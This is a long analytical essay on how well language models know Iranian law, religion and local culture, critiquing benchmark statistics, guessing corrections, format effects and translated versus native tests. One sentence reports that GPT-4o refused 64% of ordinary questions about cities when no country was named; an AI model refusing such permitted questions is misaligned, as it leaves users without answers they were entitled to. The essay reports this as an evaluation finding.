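GPT-4.1 was the only model to score above 50% on the combined measure. On religion, Gemini 2.0 Flash also passed 50% and scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. Farsi and colleagues write that commercial models consistently outperformed open ones, but in law and religion this was true only of the top commercial models, since the open model QwQ-32B-Preview beat four of the eight.

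The five models adapted to Persian did poorly, with combined scores from 26.3% for Maral to 31.7% for Dorna2. According to *TARAZ*, PersianMind's makers adapted an older Llama model by adding 10,000 Persian tokens and training it further on Persian text, while Maral's makers used machine-translated instructions. Neither method necessarily teaches a model any Iranian law.

Dorna even scored below the Llama model it was built from, both on law and religion and on average across the benchmark. Farsi and colleagues suggest this is because Dorna wasn't trained on cognitive or mathematical tasks. But the two models had almost the same arithmetic scores, 10.3% and 10.4%, so a lack of mathematical training is a weak explanation.

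Grouping tests into categories can also hide a low score. The benchmark includes 777 questions from Iranian school literature courses, and no model reached 46% on them. They belong to the "Persian linguistic" category, where GPT-4.1 averaged 81.8% because it did well on proverbs, verbs and words with several meanings. A reader who saw only the category scores would not know that GPT-4.1 got fewer than half of the literature questions right.

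### How certain the scores are

The usual margin-of-error formula gives these 95% intervals for GPT-4.1:

| Test | Questions | Score | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-Law | 300 | 53.7% | ±5.6 points | 48.0–59.3% |
| Religion-Rules | 175 | 52.0% | ±7.4 points | 44.6–59.4% |

The margin for the combined score is half of √(5.6² + 7.4²), or about 4.6 points. So GPT-4.1's true score on questions of this kind could be from 48% to 57%, and the finding that one model passed 50% might not hold on a new set of questions. GPT-4.1's score is also the highest of 41, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

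Gemini 2.0 Flash's combined score has the same margin. If the two scores were independent, the margin for the difference between them would be √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. GPT-4.1's lead of 3.4 points is well within that margin.

This calculation is a little too cautious, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison ignores the questions that both got right or both got wrong. If b questions were right only for the first model and c only for the second, the test statistic is approximately

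z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. In the engineering study, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 4.8 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but the paired analysis by Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad reduced it to about 2.8.

GPT-4.1's combined lead of 3.4 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash is unlikely to be significant even in a paired test. It would be significant only if the two models differed, with one right and the other wrong, on fewer than about 14% of the questions. In the engineering study, a single model's results differed between Persian and English on at least that share of questions, and models from two different companies would almost certainly differ on more.

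On the law questions alone, GPT-4.1 got 161 of 300 right and Gemini got 137, a lead of 8 points. The margin of error on that difference is also about 8 points if the scores are independent. A paired comparison would probably have a smaller margin, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so GPT-4.1 was probably better at Iranian law. In religion, Gemini got 93 right and GPT-4.1 got 91, which is too close to show which model was better.

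Running the test again doesn't remove this uncertainty. Farsi and colleagues ran eight open models three times on six of the tests, and no score changed by more than one point. They take this as evidence that the results represent the models' true performance. The repeat runs do show that the software is reliable, but a model could get the same unlucky score every time because the 300 questions don't change.

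### Choosing a fair comparison

GPT-4.1 scored 90.9% on common-sense reasoning and 52.8% on law. Some of this gap must come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the model's knowledge of Iran, because lawyers with doctorates wrote the law questions, while the common-sense category includes elementary science and everyday reasoning.

MELAC also contains a harder general test, the translated version of MMLU-Pro, on which GPT-4.1 scored 50.5%. By this comparison, the model did slightly better on Iranian law and religion than on general professional subjects.

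The raw scores aren't directly comparable either, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and guessing earns less. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share it knows is

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where s is its score and k the number of options. Farsi and colleagues don't say how many options the Iran-Law and Religion-Rules questions have. Four is a reasonable assumption, since the weakest models scored around 25% on both tests. With four options for law and religion and ten for MMLU-Pro, the corrected scores are:

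| Model | Law and religion | Corrected | Translated MMLU-Pro | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 37% | 50.5% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 30% | 47.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 11% | 42.8% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.5% | 7% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 8% | 25.7% | 17% |

The correction reverses the order of GPT-4.1's two scores. Its score on law and religion is now about 8 points lower than its score on general professional subjects, with a margin of error of about 7 points. On law alone, its corrected score is 38%, or 42% if the questions have five options.

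The gap is much wider for the larger open models, at 25 points for Qwen3-32B and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. These comparisons also avoid the problem of the two scoring methods, because both scores in each one were obtained the same way. Blind guessing would give a combined score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases, and ten of the 41 models fall in that range. The test can't show whether those ten answer questions about Iranian law and religion any better than chance.

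MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect comparison. It has many calculation problems, which are harder to solve without writing out the steps, and translation may have damaged some questions. Both would lower the general score and make the gap look smaller than it is. A better comparison test would have the same number of options, the same scoring method and questions of similar difficulty for an educated Iranian.

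### Newer models on Iranian law

All 41 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best current models know. *TUSI*, published in November 2026, has a more recent result. Besides the consultation questions, it contains about 500 four-option questions from the Iranian bar exam. Karimi and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 57.5% on these and Gemma 3 27B scored 33.0%.

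Gemma 3 27B allows a comparison of the two tests, because it had scored 36.3% on Iran-Law. Its two scores differ by about 3 points, well within the margin of error, so the tests may be about equally hard. If they are, DeepSeek V4 Flash would score near GPT-4.1 on Iran-Law, or a little higher. However, one shared model is weak evidence. Karimi and colleagues also ran a compressed version of Gemma, and DeepSeek's training data may have included old bar exams.

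Letting a model consult the law also changes what a test measures. When Karimi and colleagues gave Gemma passages from Iranian legal texts, its bar exam score rose to 36.8% with ordinary retrieval and to 37.7% with a method that also followed links between related articles. A service whose chatbot will have access to the statutes should test it with that access.

The engineering exam also covers newer models. GPT-5 scored 79.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.3% over both languages. These scores suggest that such models now have little trouble reading difficult Persian, but they don't measure how well the models know Iranian law.

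### How much the format changes the answers

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much small changes in presentation alter a model's answers to questions about values. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, for example putting "not at all important" first instead of "very important". In others they asked for the option's number instead of its text.

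Both changes shifted the answers, though neither affects the meaning of a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore find that a model's values resemble one country's, then reverse the options and find that they resemble another's.

Leaving out a neutral option had an even clearer effect. An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, it chose the neutral midpoint every time the scale had one, and favoured some countries over others only when the scale had none. They caution that their own experiments are also limited, and that such surveys are not fundamentally invalid.

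This finding applies only partly to questions of knowledge. A model that has learned that an only daughter inherits everything under Ja'fari law can choose that option wherever it appears. A model that hasn't learned the rule is much like one with no settled opinion, and the format can determine its answer. On the corrected figures, GPT-4.1 lacked the knowledge to answer more than 60% of the Iranian questions. Changing the format would still have a fairly small effect on its total score, because some wrong guesses would become right and some right guesses would become wrong. The engineering results had this pattern, with many changed answers and nearly equal totals.

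Farsi and colleagues checked one format change, replacing numbered options with lettered ones for six open models. Average scores changed by about 2 points at most, although Qwen3-32B lost 3.6 points on the harder science questions. They conclude that the models have no strong format bias, but they used science and common-sense tests on which these models averaged 73% to 87%, so there were few guesses for the format to influence. The same check on Iran-Law could well produce larger shifts. They also didn't report trying a different order of options, which affected results in the values survey.

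MELAC required every model to pick an answer, so a confident mistake and a blind guess look the same in the results. The Iranian advice service could add an "I don't know" option and count how often a model chooses it.

The service could also ask each four-option question four times, moving the correct answer to a different position each time, and give credit only if the model gets it right every time. Testing 500 questions this way would take 2,000 queries per model. A model that always picked the first option would get no credit, and one that guessed at random would pass one question in 256 on average.

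## What a low score shows and does not show

Farsi and colleagues took the low scores on Iranian law and religion as a sign of "limited cultural understanding". Missing knowledge would explain such scores, but so would several other things. A model may read Persian badly, the questions may be too hard for most people, or the answer key may be wrong. The model may also have learned the answer and fail to produce it when asked. Each explanation has its own check:

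| Possible cause | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Persian | Ask the same questions in English, and test Persian reading separately | Much higher scores in English, or poor reading |
| Hard questions | Give the test to educated local people | They score low too |
| A faulty key | Have outside experts answer without seeing the key | They agree with one another but not with the key |
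| Knowledge the model doesn't retrieve | Reword the question, name the country, allow reasoning | Scores rise although the model has no new facts |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the exact rule with the question | Scores rise only then |

Weak Persian can't fully explain low scores on law and religion. The Iranian benchmark has two tests in which a model answers questions about a Persian passage. Gemma 3 27B averaged 74.7% on them but only 30.5% on law and religion. But PersianMind averaged 33.2% on the reading tests, so its low score on law and religion is a poor measure of its knowledge of Iran.

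A faulty answer key can't explain much of the low score either. A model that knew every answer would lose marks only where the key was wrong, so it would score GPT-4.1's 53.7% on law only if about 46% of the key's answers were wrong. That is hard to believe, because three lawyers wrote and cross-checked the questions. Without a human score, it is harder to rule out that the questions are just difficult. If educated Iranians also got about half of them right, the test would be one for specialists, and GPT-4.1 would know about as much as an educated Iranian.

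The last check in the table works only if the model receives the right rule. When Karimi and colleagues let Gemma draw on Iranian legal texts, its bar exam score rose by less than five points. Either the search found the wrong passages or Gemma couldn't apply the right ones. Giving Gemma the exact article would show which of these happened.

### Knowledge that a model fails to retrieve

A language model can reproduce a fact in one setting and miss it in another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it finish the sentence or answer a question. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions without the passage. Two of these questions reversed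 the fact, for example by naming a club and asking which band first played there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

The gap is wider because a model needed only one success out of two to get credit for storing a fact, but four out of four to get credit for knowing it. Wikipedia is also among the texts most likely to be in training data, so the 95% figure is unlikely to carry over to Iranian tenancy law. The results for obscure facts are more relevant to local knowledge. The best models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 points lower.

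A low score on open-ended questions can hide knowledge that multiple choice would reveal, because listed options make an answer easier to retrieve. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in each of ten cultures. The models picked the right figure 67% of the time when the question listed all ten cultures' figures for a role, but only 26% of the time when they had to supply the name themselves. The Iranian questions on law and religion were already multiple choice, so failed retrieval probably explains less of those scores.

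Chelombitko and colleagues go further and argue that models hold cultural distinctions internally but suppress them when they write. Their evidence is that a simple classifier identified a figure's culture from a model's internal activity 79% of the time. However, a classifier that used only the spelling of the names could reach about 60%. The prompt also contained the name, so the result doesn't show that the model could have produced the name unaided. The answer key also lists Thor as the supreme sky god of the Norse, although a footnote in the paper names Odin as the chief god, so a model could lose a mark for a defensible answer.

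A model may also be able to give the local answer but respond as if the question were about somewhere else. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is right for most pumpkins there. They then tested seven models with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Scores were usually more than 10 points higher with the sentence. For GPT-4o, the rise was 7 to 15 points in the four countries where the local language wasn't English.

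Some of that rise has causes other than naming the country. The prompts with the sentence were in English and those without it were in the local language, so the comparison also reflects how well each model handled the language of the prompt. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt didn't name a country, and a refusal couldn't count as correct.

### Separating language from knowledge

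Asking the same questions in English and Persian can help show whether weak Persian lowers a model's score, but equal scores are ambiguous. The model may be equally good at both languages, or it may read English better but recall Iranian facts more easily in Persian, so that these differences cancel out. *The Masked Advantage* tries to separate the two effects by adding questions that need no local knowledge.

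The study covers 79 models and 13 locales, each a language paired with the place its questions concern. The 2,058 general questions are culture-agnostic and come from Global MMLU. The local questions come from regional exam collections, with 1,000 for Chinese but only 185 for Persian and 73 for Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and native speakers removed poor translations and questions that needed no local knowledge. The models answered both sets in English and in the locale's language.

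Subtracting one percentage from another would be misleading here, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and a gain of 5 points is a bigger achievement at 90% than at 50%. The researchers instead used a one-parameter item response model, also called a Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

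When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A program adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Each language model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, but a question keeps the same difficulty in both languages. Difficulty therefore cancels out when one subtracts a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language.

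The study uses three differences:

- General gap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- Local gap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- Knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

For a group of five languages (Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch), the average general gap was −0.76 and the average local gap was −0.07. The knowledge gap is −0.07 − (−0.76) = +0.69. The paper reports +0.68 because the figures were rounded separately.

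If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the gap of −0.76 for general questions lowers that chance to 41% in the local language, while the gap of −0.07 for local questions lowers it only to 58%. The study attributes the 17-point difference to easier access to local knowledge in the local language.

The general gap was never positive and averaged −0.79 across all models and locales. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-locale combinations. The local gap varied more, averaging +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but it was negative or close to zero for most other languages. The leading commercial models' scores fell the least when the questions were not in English, and these models usually answered local questions better in the local language.

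### Limits of the knowledge gap

Part of the knowledge gap may come from translation errors. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language, so translation errors would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the local ones. Both effects increase the gap. Native speakers screened the English translations, which limits the effect on the local questions. For translations out of English, Thellmann and colleagues estimated an average loss of around 4 points in their study. A drop from 60% to 56% equals 0.16 on the ability scale, nearly a quarter of the 0.69 gap. Contamination also increases the gap, because a model is most likely to have seen a question in its original language.

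The formula also doesn't account for guessing. On a four-option test, even a model with very weak Persian will score about 25% by guessing, so on hard questions its scores in the two languages are close together. If the local questions are harder than the general ones, this makes the language gap on local questions look smaller than it is and the knowledge gap look larger. But guessing can't reverse a gap, so it doesn't explain why models did better on Chinese questions in Chinese. The direction of the result is probably right, though 0.7 may well be too high.

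Even an exact knowledge gap would show only which language gives better access to the knowledge, not how much the model knows. For example, two models that get 90% and 40% of the local questions right in English would score 89% and 38% in the local language if both had a local gap of −0.07. If both also had a general gap of −0.76, both would have a knowledge gap of +0.69, although the first knows far more about the country. *The Masked Advantage* concludes that weak local-language results stem largely from limited proficiency, not missing cultural knowledge, but its method can't establish this. The share of questions a model misses in both languages would be better evidence of what it doesn't know.

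For Persian, the published comparisons imply that general-purpose models had an average local gap of about −0.04, so translating Iranian questions into English would hardly change a typical model's score. Improving a model's Persian might raise it more, because the average general gap in Persian was about −0.89. Removing a gap of that size would raise GPT-4.1's score on law and religion from 53% to 73%.

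That is an upper limit, because part of the general gap comes from facts that models learned in English and recall less well in Persian, a problem that hardly applies to Iranian law. Strong models also have much smaller gaps. GPT-5 scores nearly the same in Persian and English on the Iranian engineering exam, which implies a gap of −0.09. Removing a gap of that size would add only about two points to GPT-4.1's score. Weak Persian is therefore probably a minor cause of GPT-4.1's low score, though it could be a larger cause for small open models.

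### How much local text models learn from

If a model misses a question in both languages, even when the question names the country and the model has time to reason, it probably never learned the answer. The Basque experiment by Etxaniz and colleagues is good evidence that this happens. Further training on Basque text raised a model's score on questions about local topics even when they were asked in English, where a better command of Basque can't explain the gain.

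Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers study open collections of web text. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) examined 30.9 billion documents. They could infer the region from the web address for about a quarter of the documents. They sorted the topics into 14 kinds of cultural content, such as values and artefacts, and also recorded what 277 cultural benchmarks cover.

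All 266 combinations of world region and kind of content had at least 50 documents, though the amounts differed more than a hundredfold. Dividing the documents more finely, by language and country, showed more gaps. Of these smaller combinations, 7.7% had fewer than 50 documents and no benchmark, so a model might have learned almost nothing about them and no test would show it. Another 63.9% had at least 50 documents but no benchmark. Chichewa in Malawi had 546 documents in all, compared with 1.33 billion for English in Britain.

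These counts are only a rough guide to what a model could have learned. Two people who sorted a sample of topics agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.25, and the automatic labels matched their consensus in only 22% of cases. Fifty documents is also a low threshold, and all fifty may lack the fact needed to answer a question. An earlier version of the analysis found almost nothing on the Caribbean, but only because it used a small sample of the English text. Someone building a legal test would learn more by searching such a collection for the rule itself. If the rule doesn't appear, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation for a low score.

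*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, 2025) reports indirect evidence that models lack knowledge of some cultures. Cultures with little data were less susceptible to cultural bias in the models, probably because the models knew little about them.

Local material also becomes scarcer in the later stages of training. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The model labelled 65% of the samples from a web collection as containing cultural content, compared with 12% in a dataset that teaches models to follow instructions and under 1% in one that trains reasoning. Sahu and colleagues dispute the common assumption that models already hold enough cultural knowledge and need only the right prompt.

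The figures from Sahu and colleagues don't settle whether the assumption they dispute is wrong. Their web sample had 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so small languages had far more weight than in the full collection. Models also learn most of their facts from web text in the first stage of training. A shortage of local material later in training could leave those facts in place but make them harder to retrieve, which would support the assumption.

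### Whether a high score shows understanding

Some researchers doubt that even a perfect score would show that a model understands a culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that people create culture as they deal with one another, so no list of facts can capture it. In one of their examples, an American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda" may be showing that they come from the Midwest. But "Midwesterners say pop" is also something people say about Midwesterners, and they can go on believing it after the habit has faded.

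Datasets of cultural facts mined from online discussions collect what people say about groups. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these datasets mainly record stereotypes and leave out habits nobody thinks worth mentioning. This objection applies less to BLEnD, whose respondents answered questions about everyday life in their own countries. It applies very little to tests of law, because legal rules, such as those for dividing an estate in the Iranian Civil Code, don't depend on what people say about a group.

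Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first decide what a product is for and who will use it. They suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. That advice suits a service with known users better than it suits a benchmark for comparing 41 models.

A model can also know a local convention and not use it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations with hints about the user's country, such as a French phone number, and then had models read a measurement from a picture. With two hints, the models could almost always name the country but were much worse at choosing its units. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for the bigger models. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language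 Models* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B could recognise taboos and still fail to respect them.

In *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026), ten models judged whether someone's behaviour in a short scenario was acceptable. They answered once with only a label, such as yes or no, and once with an explanation of two to four sentences, which GPT-5 graded from 0 to 1. No model scored above 0.55 for covering the essential parts of the norm, or above 0.58 for fitting the explanation to the particular ethnic, religious or regional group. They scored higher, from 0.54 to 0.79, for interpreting symbols. Models could often choose the right label without stating the norm behind it.

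Vo and Koyejo conclude that scoring only the labels overestimates cultural competence, but their results are mixed. Models usually got more labels right when they didn't have to explain them, but when rare and common labels counted equally, they averaged 0.74 with explanations and 0.67 without. It is also hard to say how low 0.55 is, since many people follow customs they couldn't explain in four sentences. Two of the four sets of scenarios draw on collections that Zhou and colleagues cite as examples of mining online discussion, so a model could get full marks for fluently explaining a stereotype.

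### Testing how cultures relate

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a 2026 study of eight models, tests whether a model captures how cultures are alike and how they differ. The researchers asked the same questions about each of 170 countries, in nine areas such as food, religion and currency, and recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer. They then compared the answers for every pair of countries to map which ones each model treats as similar.

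For each area, one number counts the distinct patterns in the map and another measures how much countries have in common. Currency has many patterns, and countries share little. Religion has few patterns, and countries fall into separate blocs. Food has many patterns, but countries share ingredients and ways of cooking. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports that all eight models treated food like currency, as if no country's cooking resembled another's. Such a model might identify fesenjan as an Iranian dish but not connect it to Azerbaijan, where people also cook it.

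The researchers then tested whether this mattered in practice. Six models recommended recipes to simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had done well on the map, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they are strong on factual benchmarks. The new measure was a better predictor than existing measures of how well a model served users from unfamiliar backgrounds.

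Because the study tested only six models, that result could reflect some other difference between Llama and Gemma. The human standard was also limited, since it came from 80 people who ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Volunteers who rated some of the conversations found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. The study left out the large commercial models, and it tested tasks such as recommending breakfast, which are very different from explaining tenancy law.

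*Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, makes the broader case for this kind of test, arguing that culture keeps changing, so a system needs to be able to adapt even when it already knows a user's background.

### Why the facts still matter

Good advice requires factual knowledge, though knowledge alone isn't enough. In the experiment with measurement units, for example, most models came closer to choosing the right units when the user stated their country outright, but Llama didn't, apparently because it couldn't connect countries with their units. Careful reasoning can help a model apply a convention only if the model has already learned it.

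The critics' own examples depend on facts too. Zhou and colleagues mention a shopping agent that avoids food forbidden by a religion's dietary laws, and that agent has to know what the laws forbid. If the Iranian advice service's chatbot gets most inheritance questions wrong, and the service has ruled out a faulty answer key and badly worded questions, staff should answer those calls themselves. If the chatbot gets nearly all of them right, the service can move on to written questions in callers' own words, to find out whether the chatbot asks about the dead man's religion before dividing his estate.

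## Whether local tests should replace general ones

Once a country has a good test of its own law and customs, people choosing a chatbot there may wonder whether they still need a general benchmark such as MMLU. If local tests replaced general ones, developers, buyers and governments would ignore scores on translated general tests and rely only on native question sets.

### The case on each side

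The case for replacing general tests is that a test should measure what a model's users need. A tenant in Tehran gains nothing from a model's knowledge of American property law, and a translated test can mark an answer wrong when it is correct under Iranian law. General scores can also mislead developers, since Basque training improved one model's local score but lowered its global one. MMLU, a general test, also barely separates the leading models any more.

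The case against replacing general tests is that a model that does well on one knowledge test usually does well on others. The 11 models in MultiLoKo ranked the same on local questions as on translated ones, and most rank changes in Global MMLU were small. An existing translated test can therefore identify the strongest model, while a local test costs money, goes out of date and often has too few questions for a precise score. Without a shared test, it is also hard to tell whether a model serves Iranians worse than it serves Germans.

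Much of this disagreement comes from confusing how a model ranks against others with how accurate it is. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a translated general test, and 50%, 40% and 30% on Iranian law. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the general test identifies the best one for Iranian law. But an advice service using that model would give wrong legal information half the time, and its operators could not predict this from the general scores. Most of the evidence below concerns ranking.

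### Native tests and human ratings

The best-known evidence for native tests comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They compared how 30 models ranked on several benchmarks with how they ranked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. These are some of the results for Chinese:

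| Test | Origin | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic word problems) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (questions from Chinese exams) | Native | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Translated by software | 0.47 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | Translated | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that translating benchmarks isn't enough and that localised ones are crucial. Comparing CMMLU with MMLU is reasonable because both are large sets of exam questions. Translation errors probably explain little of the gap between CMMLU and the machine-translated MMLU, because human translation closed only about 7% of it.

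The result still comes from only one native test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU. These intervals overlap a good deal, and chance may account for some of the difference, but it could be real because both correlations come from the same models.

Thellmann and colleagues raise the more serious objection that such comparisons don't control for a model's general strength. A strong model tends to win votes by writing better essays and code, and it also tends to pass exams. CMMLU scores could therefore track the votes closely even if no voter cared whether a model knew anything about China. The arithmetic result makes this more plausible, since translated word problems require no knowledge of China but matched the votes better than Chinese exams did.

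Votes are also a poor measure of local knowledge. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages and found that 30% to 45% of the requests in every language were writing tasks. A user who does ask about tenancy law may not know which of the two answers is right, and may vote for the one that reads better.

A buyer who relies on people's ratings of answers to mostly general questions may choose a model that knows much less about the country. For *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), Lillepalu and Alumäe had people compare 12 models' answers to 57 questions, 47 from an English set and ten specific to Estonia. These ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with scores on Estonian state exams, but at most 0.72 with scores on a quiz from an Estonian board game, most of it about Estonia. With 12 models, that difference could be chance. But the raters preferred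 Gemma 2 27B's answers to GPT-4o's, even though Gemma got only 41% of the quiz right and GPT-4o got 77%.

Lillepalu and Alumäe also cite a Korean result, in which the native KMMLU had a correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU. Native tests therefore correlated better with human rankings than translated MMLU did in both Chinese and Korean, but by different amounts, and neither comparison shows that local knowledge caused the advantage.

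### What a translated score predicts

Thellmann and colleagues designed their study to account for the models' general strength. They first compared how 29 models ranked on a native test and on MMLU translated into the same language, for seven such pairs of tests. About 22 of the 406 possible pairs of models swap order between the two rankings when Kendall's tau is 0.89, and about 100 do when it is 0.51.

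They then asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native one. A teacher could do something similar with school grades, by guessing each pupil's history grade from age and reading level, then checking whether the maths grade improves the guess. Thellmann and colleagues predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score:

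native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

A program chooses a, b, c and d to fit the 29 models as closely as possible. R² is the share of the variation between models that the formula explains. If including the translated score hardly raises R², that score adds little to what size and reading ability already indicate.

| Native test | Ranking agreement (tau) | Rise in R², in percentage points | Evidence that the translated score helps |
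|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Estonian state exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian part of INCLUDE | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Estonian part of INCLUDE | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | 0.51 | 3.5 | Not significant |

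Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust only if it stayed significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. The result for the Danish exams, for example, lost significance when they removed the Llama models.

The rises in R² are hard to compare directly because the starting points differ. For the Estonian exams, size and reading ability already explained 95.4% of the variation, so the extra 2.4 points were about half of what remained. For SwedishFacts, the published figures imply that all three predictors together explained about 40%. With so much variation unexplained, a rise of 3.5 points could easily be chance (p = 0.242).

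These results show that a buyer looking for the model with the most knowledge of Sweden shouldn't rely on translated MMLU. The translated score may still help predict that knowledge, though. The 95% interval for the rise runs from 0 to 16 points, the team found weak signs of a link after accounting for each model's English MMLU score, and the ranking agreement of 0.51 is well above zero.

The reason is less certain, because SwedishFacts was the only one of the seven native tests that required free answers. Models often miss facts in free answers that they can pick from a list, so the low agreement could come from the Swedish content, the answer format or both. The Danish exams suggest that local content alone doesn't change the ranking much, since about 95% of their questions need local knowledge and agreement was still 0.82. Researchers could settle this by adding answer options to the SwedishFacts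 questions, or by testing the same models on free-answer questions unrelated to Sweden.

Iran-Law is multiple choice, so the Danish exams are its closest counterpart here. Translated MMLU would probably put strong and weak models in roughly the right order on Iranian law, but it would be less help with models that score near chance. In the Iranian results, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly above Gemma 3 27B on law and religion, although it scored 11 points lower on translated MMLU-Pro.

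### A native test that tracks an English one

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that even native exam questions fail to measure how well a model handles a language. Their ranking of six models on INCLUDE correlated at 0.83 with the ranking on English MMLU-Pro, but at −0.26 with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If this held in general, exams from dozens of countries would measure little that an English test doesn't.

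The six "models" are actually three, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each tested with and without a mode in which it reasons before answering. Reasoning raised scores on INCLUDE considerably but often did not improve user ratings. The correlation of 0.83 may mean only that reasoning helps with exam questions in any language.

With six entries, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant in the usual two-sided test. The correlation of 0.83 falls just short, though it passes the one-sided test that Skorobogat and colleagues used. The correlation of −0.26 is compatible with a wide range of true correlations, including a fairly strong positive one.

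Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the errors that Qwen3-235B made on INCLUDE in 11 languages. Most came from wrong or missing facts rather than from misreading the question, and in Bengali and Chinese the share was over 96%. They consider this a weakness of INCLUDE because they want to measure language ability, but it makes the test more useful for checking whether a model has learned a country's rules.

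One proposal is to measure language ability by having a model translate a text from English into another language and back, and then having a second model check whether the meaning was preserved. Scores from this method had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings across the same six entries. It could be a simple way to check a model's Persian, but a model can translate a question about inheritance perfectly without knowing who inherits.

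The Chinese and INCLUDE results may be compatible, although they look contradictory. Wu and colleagues compared 30 models and found that native exam scores correlated with the ratings. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength and found no such correlation. One would expect this difference if general strength had produced most of the correlation among the 30 models. Confirming this would require testing a few dozen models of similar strength.

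### Cost, precision and comparability

Wu and colleagues estimate that the non-English benchmarks published from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million, assuming 10 cents per example. Ten cents may be realistic for labelling a news article, but it is far too low for a legal question. If lawyers charge $40 per question, as assumed earlier, 500 questions for each of 190 countries would cost $3.8 million, with further costs whenever the law changed.

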